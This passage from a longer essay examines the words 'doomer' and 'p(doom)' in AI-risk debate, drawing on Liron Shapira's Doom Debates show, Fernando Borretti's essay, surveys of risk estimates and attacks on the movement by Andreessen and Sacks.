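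Someone who replies "yes, I'm a doomer, so what's wrong with the argument?" accepts the label only for that exchange, to get back to the subject. Onlookers will probably recognize the irony because they have just read the insult. Nobody seems to have collected such replies, so it is hard to say how common they are or whether they work.

People who use "doomer" as shorthand may not be describing themselves. The LessWrong user who reported its use at Open Philanthropy and Constellation didn't say whether people there applied it to themselves. Many people who work on AI risk think extinction is possible but unlikely, and "doomer" is a handy word for their more pessimistic colleagues. The user who wrote the post suggested another reason why so few people call themselves doomers, which is that people don't need a label for beliefs that everyone around them shares.

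### Doom Debates

Shapira is a software engineer who founded a relationship-coaching company. He came across Yudkowsky's writing in 2007, when he was 20. He recalled in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!* that two years later he went to Yudkowsky's home once a week for about eight weeks and sat beside him to keep him working. The release of ChatGPT persuaded him that the danger was close. He led chants at PauseAI protests, argued with accelerationists on Twitter, and occasionally appeared on programmes such as Dr. Phil to argue the doomer side.

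He started Doom Debates in mid-2024. In a talk to online video makers, *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications* (2026), he said the last straw was hearing podcast guests like the investor Marc Andreessen dismiss the danger while the hosts nodded along. On his show, he asks well-informed people why they aren't as worried as he is and tries to change their minds. His guests have included the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, and Gary Marcus.

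Many of the debates follow what Shapira calls the Doom Train. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, an essay by someone who debated him at a conference, lists its eleven stops. Each stop is a claim that would let a passenger get off before reaching doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon, that intelligence brings moral goodness, or that a hostile superintelligence would spare us. Anyone who rejects all eleven is supposed to stay on to the end. This format partly answers the complaint that "doomer" replaces beliefs with identities, because each guest has to say which step of the argument they reject. Shapira and two other podcasters have discussed why only one guest has changed their mind.

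Shapira presents *Doom Debates* with many jokes. A directory listing for the show includes the line "It's time to talk about the end of the world." He sits in front of a fire, next to a figurine called Doom Dog, a variation on the cartoon dog that sits in a burning room and says "This is fine." He has dressed up as a policeman called Logic Cop to point out flaws in people's reasoning. He chose "What's your P(Doom)?" as a slogan, knowing that some people used the question to mock doomers. The show's website has a merchandise store.

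Shapira calls himself and his allies "doomers", although the name of his show, *Doom Debates*, refers to the subject rather than to the people who worry about it. He told the video makers that with his show "the doomers are getting a voice", and one episode is titled "DOOMER vs. BUILDER", with Shapira as the doomer. His conference opponent also reports that he describes himself as an AI doomer.

Shapira is serious about the mission. In a 2026 fundraising appeal, *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, he says the show aims to lower the probability of doom by giving a mainstream audience high-quality debate about AI extinction. Its audience is still small. The show gets over 20,000 hours of YouTube viewing and over 10,000 podcast downloads a month, and Shapira estimates that the Dwarkesh Podcast, a popular interview show about AI, has an audience about 25 times as large. He told the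 video makers that he had 150,000 YouTube subscribers. If that is right, viewing averages about eight minutes a month per subscriber.

Viewers have donated over $200,000, but $150,000 of that came from one person. The show spends about $150,000 a year, mostly on a producer's salary, and Shapira takes no pay. When David Sacks referred to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", he presumably had richer people in mind, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whom The Philadelphia Inquirer names among the AI safety movement's most influential donors. But Shapira does help recommend grants from a fund that Tallinn finances.

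### Shapira's case for the word

In February 2026 Shapira discussed the label with Harlan Stewart of MIRI, after acknowledging that Yudkowsky hated it. Shapira thought "doomer" would be workable because ordinary people don't find the belief behind it strange. When he asks people with no technical background whether AI might go rogue and kill everybody, they nod along, "let's say seventy-five percent of the time". He had also interviewed passers-by around the launch of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and some of them said on camera that everybody was going to die.

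He admitted that these people may not worry about an AI catastrophe, which doesn't seem quite real to them. But the promise that AI will turn the world into heaven doesn't seem quite real to them either, so he thinks they can sympathise with someone who tells them we are all going to die, and don't conclude that the speaker is crazy.

The 75% figure is an impression from conversations, and people tend to agree with a friendly stranger who begins a question with "don't you think". Shapira also appealed to surveys but didn't name any. His conference opponent cites one that gives Shapira some support. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Their median estimate for 2050 was 0.88%, and the general public's estimates were substantially higher.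 Shapira is probably right that most people don't find the idea absurd.

But he tested how people respond to the claim that AI might kill everyone, not how they respond to the word "doomer". They could agree with the claim and still think a doomer is someone who has given up. A fair test would give the same warning to two groups of strangers and introduce the speaker as a doomer to only one of them. His evidence could even count against the label, because if most people already find the danger believable, a special name for those who warn about it makes them sound more unusual than they are.

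The show's growth can't settle whether the label puts people off, because anyone who clicks on something called Doom Debates wasn't deterred by the name. Its audience also differs greatly from the general public. Shapira said that 96% of his viewers were men, and that the show is a bit niche because he likes to get into technical details. He was unhappy about the gender imbalance and blamed it on the rationalist and "AI doom" communities having started out very male.

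Shapira also uses "doomer" more loosely than most people would. In a mid-2026 interview, *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he called himself "totally a nuclear doomer" because he thinks there is a 1% chance each year that nuclear war will send humanity back to the Stone Age. He described Geoffrey Hinton as an AI doomer based on a 20% estimate. His own estimate for AI is 50% by 2050, which falls short of the 80% standard the LessWrong user first had in mind.

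Shapira calls himself a doomer, but he has not given up. He told Stewart that people like them were screaming because "we still think that the off button exists". He has children and is saving for retirement, though he spends a little more now than he otherwise would, and he is a techno-optimist about the years before superintelligence arrives.

Shapira also accepts the insult "fearmonger". He told the hosts of The Bayesian Conspiracy, a rationalist podcast, that fearmongering gets a bad rap. He thinks people are far less afraid of AI than the evidence warrants, and that in such a case "you gotta call the fearmonger to deliver some fear". He compared fear to a fever, which is unpleasant but helps the body fight an infection. One of the hosts, Eneasz Brodski, agreed about the danger but had seen people fall into serious depression over it. When Shapira asked whether he would make nearly everyone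 in the world believe that doom was likely if he could do it by snapping his fingers, Brodski said he might not.

Shapira jokes about AI risk, though he also complains that other people who discuss AI don't sound frightened enough. With a toy dog at his side, he told the video makers that they should be yelling and screaming that we are pretty doomed. He says communicators often neglect entertainment, and that people who have read as much Yudkowsky as he has tend to be painfully bad at talking to anyone else. He is serious about the argument and uses the jokes to keep people watching until they reach it.

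The label has also given him extra work. In April 2026, after the attack on Sam Altman's home, he released two episodes in three days about whether AI doomers or Yudkowsky had called for violence. In the notes to one of them, on *Doom Debates!*, he argued that AI doomers were not "calling for violence" and referred to them as "we". Someone who had never adopted the name could have condemned the attack without defending doomers as a group. But refusing the name would not have fully protected him from the accusation, since Yudkowsky had refused it and still faced questions about whether he had called for violence.

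Few advocates could call themselves doomers with as little risk as Shapira. His income comes from his own company, and he says he cares less than most people about what others think of him. He reports only a couple of nasty comments on each video and about fifty nice ones, though these come from people who chose to watch. A civil servant or university researcher would have to consider how their employer might react to the label.

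### Disliking the word without fighting it

Stewart told Shapira that he wasn't a fan of the word but sympathised with journalists, who have to explain a weird topic to readers who know little about it and need a quick way to refer to the people involved. He tries not to spread "doomer" himself, but it has stuck, and he thinks fighting it is "kind of a hopeless battle". He kept to this when the conversation turned to Dario Amodei's essay, saying "your camp" and "this thing he calls 'doomerism'".

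This is a practical policy for most advocates. Someone with two minutes on the radio probably can't both explain why superintelligence is dangerous and correct the presenter's vocabulary. By not calling themselves doomers, advocates also avoid seeming to confirm that they have given up. They can still talk to the audience of a show called Doom Debates, as Stewart did.

Stewart may be too pessimistic about journalists, though. Some already write "AI safety advocate", and a reporter in a hurry will often use whatever description the interviewee supplies. Stewart works in communications, so he is well placed to supply one. That would not keep "doomer" out of headlines, but it might keep it out of some articles, whereas the label will certainly stick if every advocate gives up contesting it.

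### How rare self-described doomers are

Spencer Kaplan, the Yale anthropologist, told TechTarget that he had never heard anyone in the field call themselves a doomer. The same article says that people sometimes apply the word to themselves but more often use it as an insult. The article appears to date from 2024, around the time Shapira started his show.

Kaplan's remark is compatible with the report from Constellation and Open Philanthropy if people there mostly used "doomer" for others. It is also compatible with Shapira calling himself one, because Shapira is a broadcaster and not a safety researcher. Kaplan might have missed some private jokes, since people can be careful about what they say in front of an anthropologist. But he had spent time in the community and was interested in how its members talked, so the people he met can't have routinely called themselves doomers.

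Calling oneself a doomer was apparently still unusual in February 2026. The video makers who listened to Shapira's talk were fellows on a programme for people who make content about AI safety. Most had come to the subject from elsewhere, and they included a book reviewer, a former lawyer and a journalist. Nine of them introduced themselves to Shapira, and eight estimated the chance of doom if somebody builds superintelligence, with answers from about 10% to 80%. None of the nine called themselves a doomer. Nobody had asked them to, but Shapira uses the word freely and would have welcomed it.

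The conference opponent is another example. Over a year, the opponent's estimate of the danger rose fivefold, to 17.42%. In the essay announcing this, the opponent thanks Shapira, praises his show, and uses "AI doomerism" as a neutral name for the view that AI will probably kill everyone, but calls only Shapira a doomer. Evidently, people can come to consider the word harmless and move a long way towards the view it describes without wanting the label for themselves.

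### A convert

The programmer and blogger Fernando Borretti wanted the label. In *The Education of a Doomer*, published in September, Borretti (2026) explains how he went from AI optimist to "AI doomer". Apart from the title and a gloomy painting of an island of the dead, little in the essay suggests that he means the word as a joke. Each part begins with what he used to believe and why, then describes what changed his mind. This is nearly the opposite of what the LessWrong user feared the label would do to people, although Borretti adopted it after he had changed his mind.

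Borretti had hoped that making AI safe would be a normal engineering problem that people would solve by experiment. Early chatbots encouraged him because they had learned from human writing and could discuss morality sensibly. But since about 2024, companies have relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success. Systems trained this way, he writes, "work exactly like Yudkowsky says". They have become more capable, harder to understand and more likely to misbehave.

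Borretti also worries about how people will support themselves. He used to assume there would always be some work for humans, or at least a state income. He now asks why a state would keep paying people who have no economic use and can't strike, especially if AI also fights its wars.

He had also assumed that people would want to stay in control of AI. He now expects them to hand control over, partly because those who do will outcompete those who don't, and partly because AI will seem better at making decisions. He draws largely on his own experience as a programmer and reader. Colleagues who used to discuss compilers and logic now discuss prompts, a professor defends using AI to write papers, and people consult ChatGPT as if it were an oracle.

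Borretti therefore uses "doomer" for a broader fear than Shapira does. Shapira fears a superintelligence that escapes human control and very likely kills everyone. Much of what Borretti fears would leave people alive, but with nothing to do and no say in how the world is run, so someone could accept most of his essay and still think that AI will never kill anybody on purpose.

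## P(doom) as an estimate, a greeting and a joke

People who work on AI risk often ask one another, "What's your p(doom)?" Borretti mostly worries about a future in which people are alive but powerless, which makes the question hard to answer because some people in the field would count that future as doom and others wouldn't.

### From a forum comment to the Federal Trade Commission

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 LessWrong comment by Tim Tyler, a programmer. He wondered why estimates of p(doom) had been too high for so long, and suggested that frightening people was good marketing. He didn't explain the notation, which is the ordinary way to write a probability. For more than a decade, the term remained shorthand among rationalists and AI researchers.

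The term P(doom) spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public. In December of that year, The New York Times called it "the morbid new statistic that is sweeping Silicon Valley" (quoted in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). Kevin Roose, who wrote the article, puts his own figure at 5–15%. Interviewers now ask powerful people for their figures too. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has answered about 15%. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have said only that theirs is above zero. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records.

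People in San Francisco ask about P(doom) as small talk. In *The doom scale*, Levin describes hearing the question at parties during almost a year at an AI start-up, "like throwing out a comment about the weather". At one party, a product manager said 35% and added that a researcher called Kevin was at about 60%, but had bought a Tesla that week and so perhaps didn't really believe it. Levin wondered whether "the end" meant the end of humanity, mass unemployment or an economic crisis, then answered maybe twenty, mainly because she is an optimist by nature.

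Her answer was polite but almost useless as a forecast, because she hadn't settled what she was forecasting and, by her own account, the number reflected her temperament.

### What a figure leaves open

A p(doom) is precise only if the speaker says what counts as doom, by when, and on what assumptions. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King lists several meanings, including the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it kills us within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die soon after somebody builds AGI. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us.

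A commenter on King's essay invented two people, Alice and Bob, to show how people can misread each other's P(doom). Both think AI will very probably take control from humans for good, and neither is especially worried that it will kill them. Alice counts the loss of control as doom, so she says 90%. Bob counts only extinction, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge, but he thinks there is a 95% chance that they won't.

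Real people also differ in what they count as doom. According to *How to define p(doom) and why it matters*, Elon Musk regards a permanent loss of human control without extinction as a good outcome. Musk's 20% therefore can't be compared directly with Dario Amodei's 25%, which is the chance he gave Axios in 2025 that things go "really, really badly".

The time frame of a P(doom) estimate is easily lost when it is repeated. Shendruk correctly quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within the next decade, but a few lines later gives it as more than 10% by 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over the four years to 2030 would be about 23% over ten years, so the error more than doubles the risk Hubinger described.

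Assumptions about what people will do matter at least as much. Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* on a November lecture by Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and now sits on its board. Christiano said that building AI as fast as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". He also gave maybe a 20% chance that, within a year, misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to go about their lives. In 2023 he had estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of a takeover. A newspaper headline at the time reported a 50% chance of "doom".

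Some people also have one figure for their own impression and another that takes other people's views into account. In 2024 Hinton put the first at more than 50% and the second at 10–20%, which is why such different estimates circulate under his name. He told CNN, in a remark quoted by Axios, that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

### One guest's three numbers

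When Shapira asked Harlan Stewart for his p(doom), Stewart apologised for doing "an annoying thing" and split the question up. He put the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 60–90%, and the chance of a disaster at over 90% if somebody built it tomorrow with current methods. Shapira then asked for a single number for the chance that, in a couple of decades, the universe's future holds less value than its past. Stewart said 75%.

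These answers can be used to work out how likely Stewart thinks it is that somebody will build superintelligence with current methods. Call that chance *b*. Let *d* be the chance of doom if it happens, *r* the chance of doom if it doesn't, and *D* the overall chance of doom. Then

*D* = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *r*

If *D* is 75%, *d* is 90%, and every other path is safe, so that *r* is zero, then *b* is 0.75 / 0.90, or about 83%. Humanity then has a 25% chance of avoiding doom. About 17 points of that come from nobody building superintelligence this way, and about 8 from people building it and getting lucky. This fits Stewart's remark that most of his optimism comes from the first possibility.

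The 83% depends heavily on the assumptions, though.

| Overall chance of doom | If built with current methods | Otherwise | Implied chance that somebody builds it that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 0% | 83% |
| 75% | 99% | 0% | 76% |
| 75% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 75% | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 0% | 67% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% | 100% |

Zero is the least believable entry in the table, because developers might use better methods than today's and still fail, and a nuclear war could destroy a great deal of value without AI being involved. Even a modest risk on the other paths lowers the implied chance.

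The calculation also treats three different outcomes as one. Shapira's definition of doom is broader than extinction, because a permanent worldwide tyranny could make the future worth less than the past even if billions of people survived. But his definition covers only the next couple of decades, while Stewart's 60–90% has no time limit. The 83% is therefore only a rough guide to what he would have to believe for his answers to be consistent.

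If governments agreed to a treaty that cut the chance of anyone building superintelligence with current methods to 10%, Stewart's p(doom) would fall from 75% to 9% under the assumptions in the table's top row. He would move from "AGI-alarmed" to "AGI-wary" on Rob Bensinger's scale without changing his mind about the technology. Two people who agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be may therefore have very different p(doom)s because they disagree about whether governments will stop people from building it.

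### What surveys find

Surveys can at least put the same question to everybody. The best-known one, from 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one question was how likely further progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some of them gave very large figures.

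This wording would have ended the misunderstanding between Alice and Bob, since both would have answered 90% or more. But because of it, nobody can tell how much of the researchers' 5% is for extinction.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the question was framed. It reported that half of the respondents had put the probability at 5% or more, which sounds alarming, but a median of 5% also means that half put it at 5% or less. Another worry was that unconcerned researchers might have dropped out. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, answers this with a pessimistic case. If the least concerned 5% of people quit early, and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the second extinction question, the true medians would be the figures now at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, both still 5%.

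Other groups have given very different answers to similar questions.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| 59 people at a summit of AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
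| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | Nearly the researchers' question, with "unimpeded" added in brackets | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| Superforecasters, mid-2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Median 2.4% |

Much of this variation probably comes from who was asked. People who attend talks on AI risk or work on it tend to be worried already. Superforecasters have the best record on ordinary questions, but they gave only a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. That is a reason to treat their low estimate of extinction risk with some caution, though they could have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and still be right about extinction.

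*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the question the researchers had answered. The models' estimate of 10% falls between the researchers' median and mean. The models learned from what people have written, so their estimate is not independent of human opinion.

Surveys that don't ask for a probability can give a different impression. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "our survey suggests not". The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could easily be more worried about misinformation, which is already here. Researchers who give low estimates may still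 want strict policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development.

### The jokes

Before Stewart gave any of his numbers, Shapira played the jingle that *Doom Debates* uses for this question. The episode's timestamps list the question with a trademark sign, as "What's Your P(Doom)?™". The show also has a merchandise store. When Stewart settled on 75%, Shapira called that pretty high and said his own figure was about 50%, "but it's creeping up".

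Part of the joke is that the format treats the possible death of everyone like a quiz-show round, and part is the precision of the numbers. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) wrote up a live debate with Shapira at a conference, and a year later published a sequel with 17.42% in the title. The decimals look like a parody of the practice, although Robins did calculate them.

He began with the claims on Shapira's Doom Train and gave each a probability. In 2025, for example, he gave 30% to the claim that intelligence yields moral goodness and 80% to a utopian future if people manage to align superintelligence, a figure he said was "based on nothing but vibes". By 2026 this method gave him a 42.22% chance of doom. He then averaged that with the superforecasters' 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050, giving them 60% of the weight:

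0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 = 17.42

Robins admits the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. The year before, he had given the superforecasters' estimate a weight of 80%, which would have produced a result of 9.15%. Changing the weight by one percentage point moves the result by about 0.4 points, so the digits after the decimal point provide no information about the danger. The calculation also mixes two questions, since the superforecasters estimated the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity, while Robins estimated the chance of doom.

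Opponents make jokes in the same notation. Grady Booch, an American software engineer, said his p(doom) was P(all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner and suffocating him). King remembers a Twitter post saying that anyone whose p(doom) was too low could now be refused entry to the effective altruists' "cuddle pile", but he couldn't find the post again.

The cuddle-pile joke is about belonging. Someone who answers "about thirty" without asking what the question means shows that they know the people and have read the arguments, and the exact figure hardly matters. The question is also a mild test. Levin felt she couldn't avoid giving a number, though she thought everyone present understood that the numbers weren't very informative.

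Joking may make the subject easier to bear, too. Levin's friends spent their days building AI models and their evenings discussing whether AI would end their existence, and few people could stay solemn about that every night. Doctors and soldiers joke about death for similar reasons. Nobody seems to have tested whether p(doom) jokes help AI researchers cope, but they probably help at least a little.

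A jingle is an odd way for someone to introduce a sincere belief that everyone they love will probably be killed. A stranger who hears the same joke, but hasn't spent years worrying about AI, may reasonably suspect that the belief isn't sincere. Critics have also cited the jokes as signs of a cult.

Even among friends, the quick question makes precision seem tiresome. Stewart had good reasons to distinguish between his estimates, but he felt he had to apologise for doing so, and Shapira then asked him to combine everything into one number anyway.

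### Whether to give a number

King wants advocates to drop the expression. He calls his essay complete speculation, informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter. He thinks "p(doom)" is ambiguous and has also become a tribal signal. People worried about AI celebrate when somebody powerful uses it, and some of them give a high figure to show which side they are on, which undermines any attempt to find out what they really think. The term also gives opponents an easy target and lets them treat everyone who uses it as one group, which they can dismiss when any member makes a bad argument.

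King also thinks that quoting P(doom) fails to persuade outsiders. He argues that most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea that AI will kill everyone strange, so hearing them together makes people reject both. When accelerationists call the number meaningless, advocates start explaining probability theory and the conversation never gets back to AI. King points out that people warned the world about nuclear war and climate change without making ordinary listeners accept a particular view of probability. He suggests that advocates tell the public "It's risky" or "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology", and describe an exact event when talking to someone comfortable with numbers.

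One commenter replied that believing AI might kill everyone is a far stronger tribal signal than any abbreviation, and a far easier target. Another difficulty is that opponents often say all technologies are risky and we are still here, which is hard to answer without saying how risky AI is.

Critics often mock the number. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls p(doom) a "pseudo-scientific manner" of expressing a belief. Shendruk calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that a rain forecast rests on physics and long records, whereas nobody has any data on extinction by AI. She adds that averaging many experts' guesses doesn't help, and that when a famous researcher gives a figure, the public is trusting the researcher's reputation.

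She is right that nobody has measured anything, and Hinton and Stewart would both agree. But people who refuse to give a number still have to decide how much caution is justified, which requires some view of how likely the danger is. Leaving that view unstated mostly makes it harder to challenge. "A serious risk" could mean 2% to one person and 60% to another, and they might campaign together for years without noticing the difference.

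A rough number can also be informative. A commenter on King's essay complained that these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way, which would make 10% mean anything from 1% to 100%. Another pointed out that the range is narrower if the factor of ten is applied to the odds, which is the sensible method. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Ten times lower is 1 to 90, or about 1%, and ten times higher is 10 to 9, or about 53%. That range is still very wide, but anyone who accepts it has rejected both the view that there is nothing to worry about and the view that doom is certain.

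*How to define p(doom) and why it matters* defends p(doom) with a thought experiment. Bets are a common way to define how strongly people believe something, but nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. Scoring forecasters doesn't work either, because a cynic can always forecast zero, knowing that nobody will be left to score the forecast if it is wrong. The essay instead imagines a genie who offers to replace the world's real future with the spin of a wheel, which lands on "lose" with probability *p* and otherwise on "win". Anyone would refuse if losing were certain and accept if winning were certain, and a person's p(doom) is the value of *p* at which they switch. Yudkowsky would accept even a tiny chance of winning, whereas Yann LeCun would refuse any chance of losing.

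The definition works only if "win" is no better than ordinary survival. Suppose someone puts the chance of doom at 10%, but imagines the wheel's "win" as a paradise and values ordinary survival at 80% of that. The real future is worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72 of a paradise, so they would accept the wheel up to a 28% chance of losing. They also have to decide what "lose" includes. But the genie's offer shows that people who laugh at p(doom) have one, because they would turn down a wheel with a 50% chance of losing.

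Comparing numbers can also show people where they disagree. Someone who finds Robins too gloomy can look through his list for the probability that seems wrong, and argue about that. And numbers make it easy to see when somebody has changed their mind. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book collects warnings on a page called *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, where Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety says in 2023 that his p(doom) is over 80% but was about 20% two years earlier. (The same page quotes a 50% estimate for "an undefined time period", which is exactly what King complains about.)

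Doomers can also give a number as a quick answer to the charge that they think doom is inevitable. Yudkowsky's estimate is over 95%, which is extremely pessimistic but leaves some room for survival, and most of the others leave far more. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is an exception, because his estimate of 99.99% amounts to certainty for most practical purposes. A percentage alone is an incomplete answer, since it can sound like a fact that nobody can change. Stewart avoided this by saying what his estimate depended on and adding that people might not build the AI.

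Events in September 2026 roughly tested King's advice. Jacob Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" was close to the one King had recommended, and his resignation post drew over 110 million views on X. But Axios reports that the warning became far more explosive after Hubinger backed it and gave his figure of more than 10%. Axios compared this to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. People outside the AI companies increasingly took Hubinger's post as a safety alarm, though many others dismissed it as a gaffe or marketing.

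That is evidence against King's view that numbers put the public off, though Hubinger's job at Anthropic surely accounted for much of the attention. We learn less from it about the expression "p(doom)", which Hubinger didn't use in his warning. He wrote that AI could kill all humans, then said how likely he thought that was within ten years.

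## Whether adopting the word defused it or confirmed the image of a sect

Advocates who call themselves doomers hope to weaken the word as an insult. If they have succeeded, it should work less well for opponents than it used to, and more people with no stake in the argument should use it as a plain description. If they have instead made their movement look like an apocalyptic sect, critics should be citing their use of the label against them. An opponent trying to prove that the movement is a cult would almost certainly mention a man who calls himself a doomer and plays a jingle before asking his guests how likely everyone is to die.

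Adopting the word may have defused it for some audiences and confirmed the image of a sect for others. It may also have done neither, because so few people adopted it. Doom Debates, a talk show about extinction, has a respectable audience for its subject. But *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the thread in which Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic had drawn 173 million views by late September. Most people who heard the warning about AI in 2026 probably didn't hear it from a self-described doomer.

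### The cult charge came first

In June 2023, a year before Doom Debates began, the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay in defence of AI on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He borrowed a distinction from the history of Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they made money from illegal sales. The campaign to regulate AI had both, he wrote, and some of the apparent Baptists were bootleggers too. Professional AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers were "paid to be doomers". (Andreessen's own firm invests in AI companies, so a reader could apply the same test to him.)

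Andreessen argued that the sincere advocates had formed a cult. He said California had produced thousands of cults, and that this one had attracted industry experts and rich donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. To support the comparison, he quoted Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society, and added references to AI in square brackets. He described the upheaval as bans, airstrikes on data centres and nuclear strikes, and the purified world that follows as one with AI bans. The faithful would be rewarded with an acknowledgement that they had been right all along.

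The last two substitutions fit poorly. A world where governments have banned superintelligence would look much like the present one, and being told "you were right" is not much of a paradise. Wikipedia's definition also includes a devout few who bring about the change or survive it, whereas Yudkowsky expects to die with everyone else. Andreessen would have had a stronger case if he had focused on the people who expect a safe superintelligence to end disease and poverty, which does sound like a religious promise.

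His evidence consisted entirely of beliefs, proposed policies and donations. He discussed only one name the advocates had given themselves, "AI notkilleveryoneism", and called it "at least clear". He used "doomer" broadly, for people worried about hate speech and jobs as well as extinction. So self-labelling didn't prompt the cult charge, which peak-oil campaigners had also faced in 2006. At most, it could have made the charge more believable.

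The word took on a political meaning that November, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Fortune (2023) quoted one user of X telling "Doomer people" that they had wasted their shot on a ridiculous stunt. An account called Beff Jezos, which promotes effective accelerationism, replied that nobody would trust effective altruists and doomers again, and accused them of planning all along to infiltrate the company. Both users treated doomers as a faction that had tried to seize a company, and what the faction called itself hardly mattered.

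### A cult or a lobby

David Sacks, Donald Trump's adviser on AI, has used the word "doomer" for several years, and his complaint has changed more than once. In August 2025 he said the doomer narratives were wrong. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) explains his reasoning. Five large American companies were competing closely, so it no longer looked likely that one model would dominate all the others. This has little bearing on the risk of extinction, because each company could still build an AI it can't control.

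In November 2025, Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and calculated that a handful of donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk. He also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

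China and the United States differ in so many other ways that the gap in opinion between them can't show what effect the donors' money had. Sacks would need evidence that American opinion soured as the spending rose, and did so on the subjects the donors paid people to talk about. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which were not the subjects the billionaires funded. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible worries about AI. If the donors meant to frighten people about extinction, their billion dollars had little effect.

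Sacks's phrase describes a lobby, whose staff don't have to believe in its cause as the members of a cult do. The accusation would therefore be just as effective if every advocate in the country refused the name "doomer". Open Philanthropy, the largest of the donors, answered that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and wanted AI's benefits too. Adelstein responded directly to the cult charge, saying he would like to see a cult devoted to saving 50,000 lives a year.

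By the spring of 2026, the Inquirer reported, super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump were labelling the AI safety community "doomers". These groups, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, accused the doomers of holding back American progress and of wanting rules that would favour Anthropic. Political professionals choose their insults with some care, so their use of this one suggests they thought it still worked after two years of cheerful self-labelling.

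### After Coxon's resignation

Coxon's thread, posted on 8 September 2026, made an argument very similar to Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma had also warned that the world was in peril when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Fortune (2026) put the audience for Leike's post at 6.1 million views and for Sharma's at about 1 million, against more than 100 million for Coxon's within days. Advocates' names for themselves had barely changed in the seven months between Sharma's post and Coxon's, so they can hardly explain the hundredfold difference in views.

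Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to study the hostile reaction. He collected over 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left", criticised the evaluation organisation METR, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All of these were older than Coxon's thread and spiked immediately after it. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to AI companies or to industry-funded political groups, including a16z and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Some had no known ties, and a few belonged to people on the left who thought the danger was industry hype.

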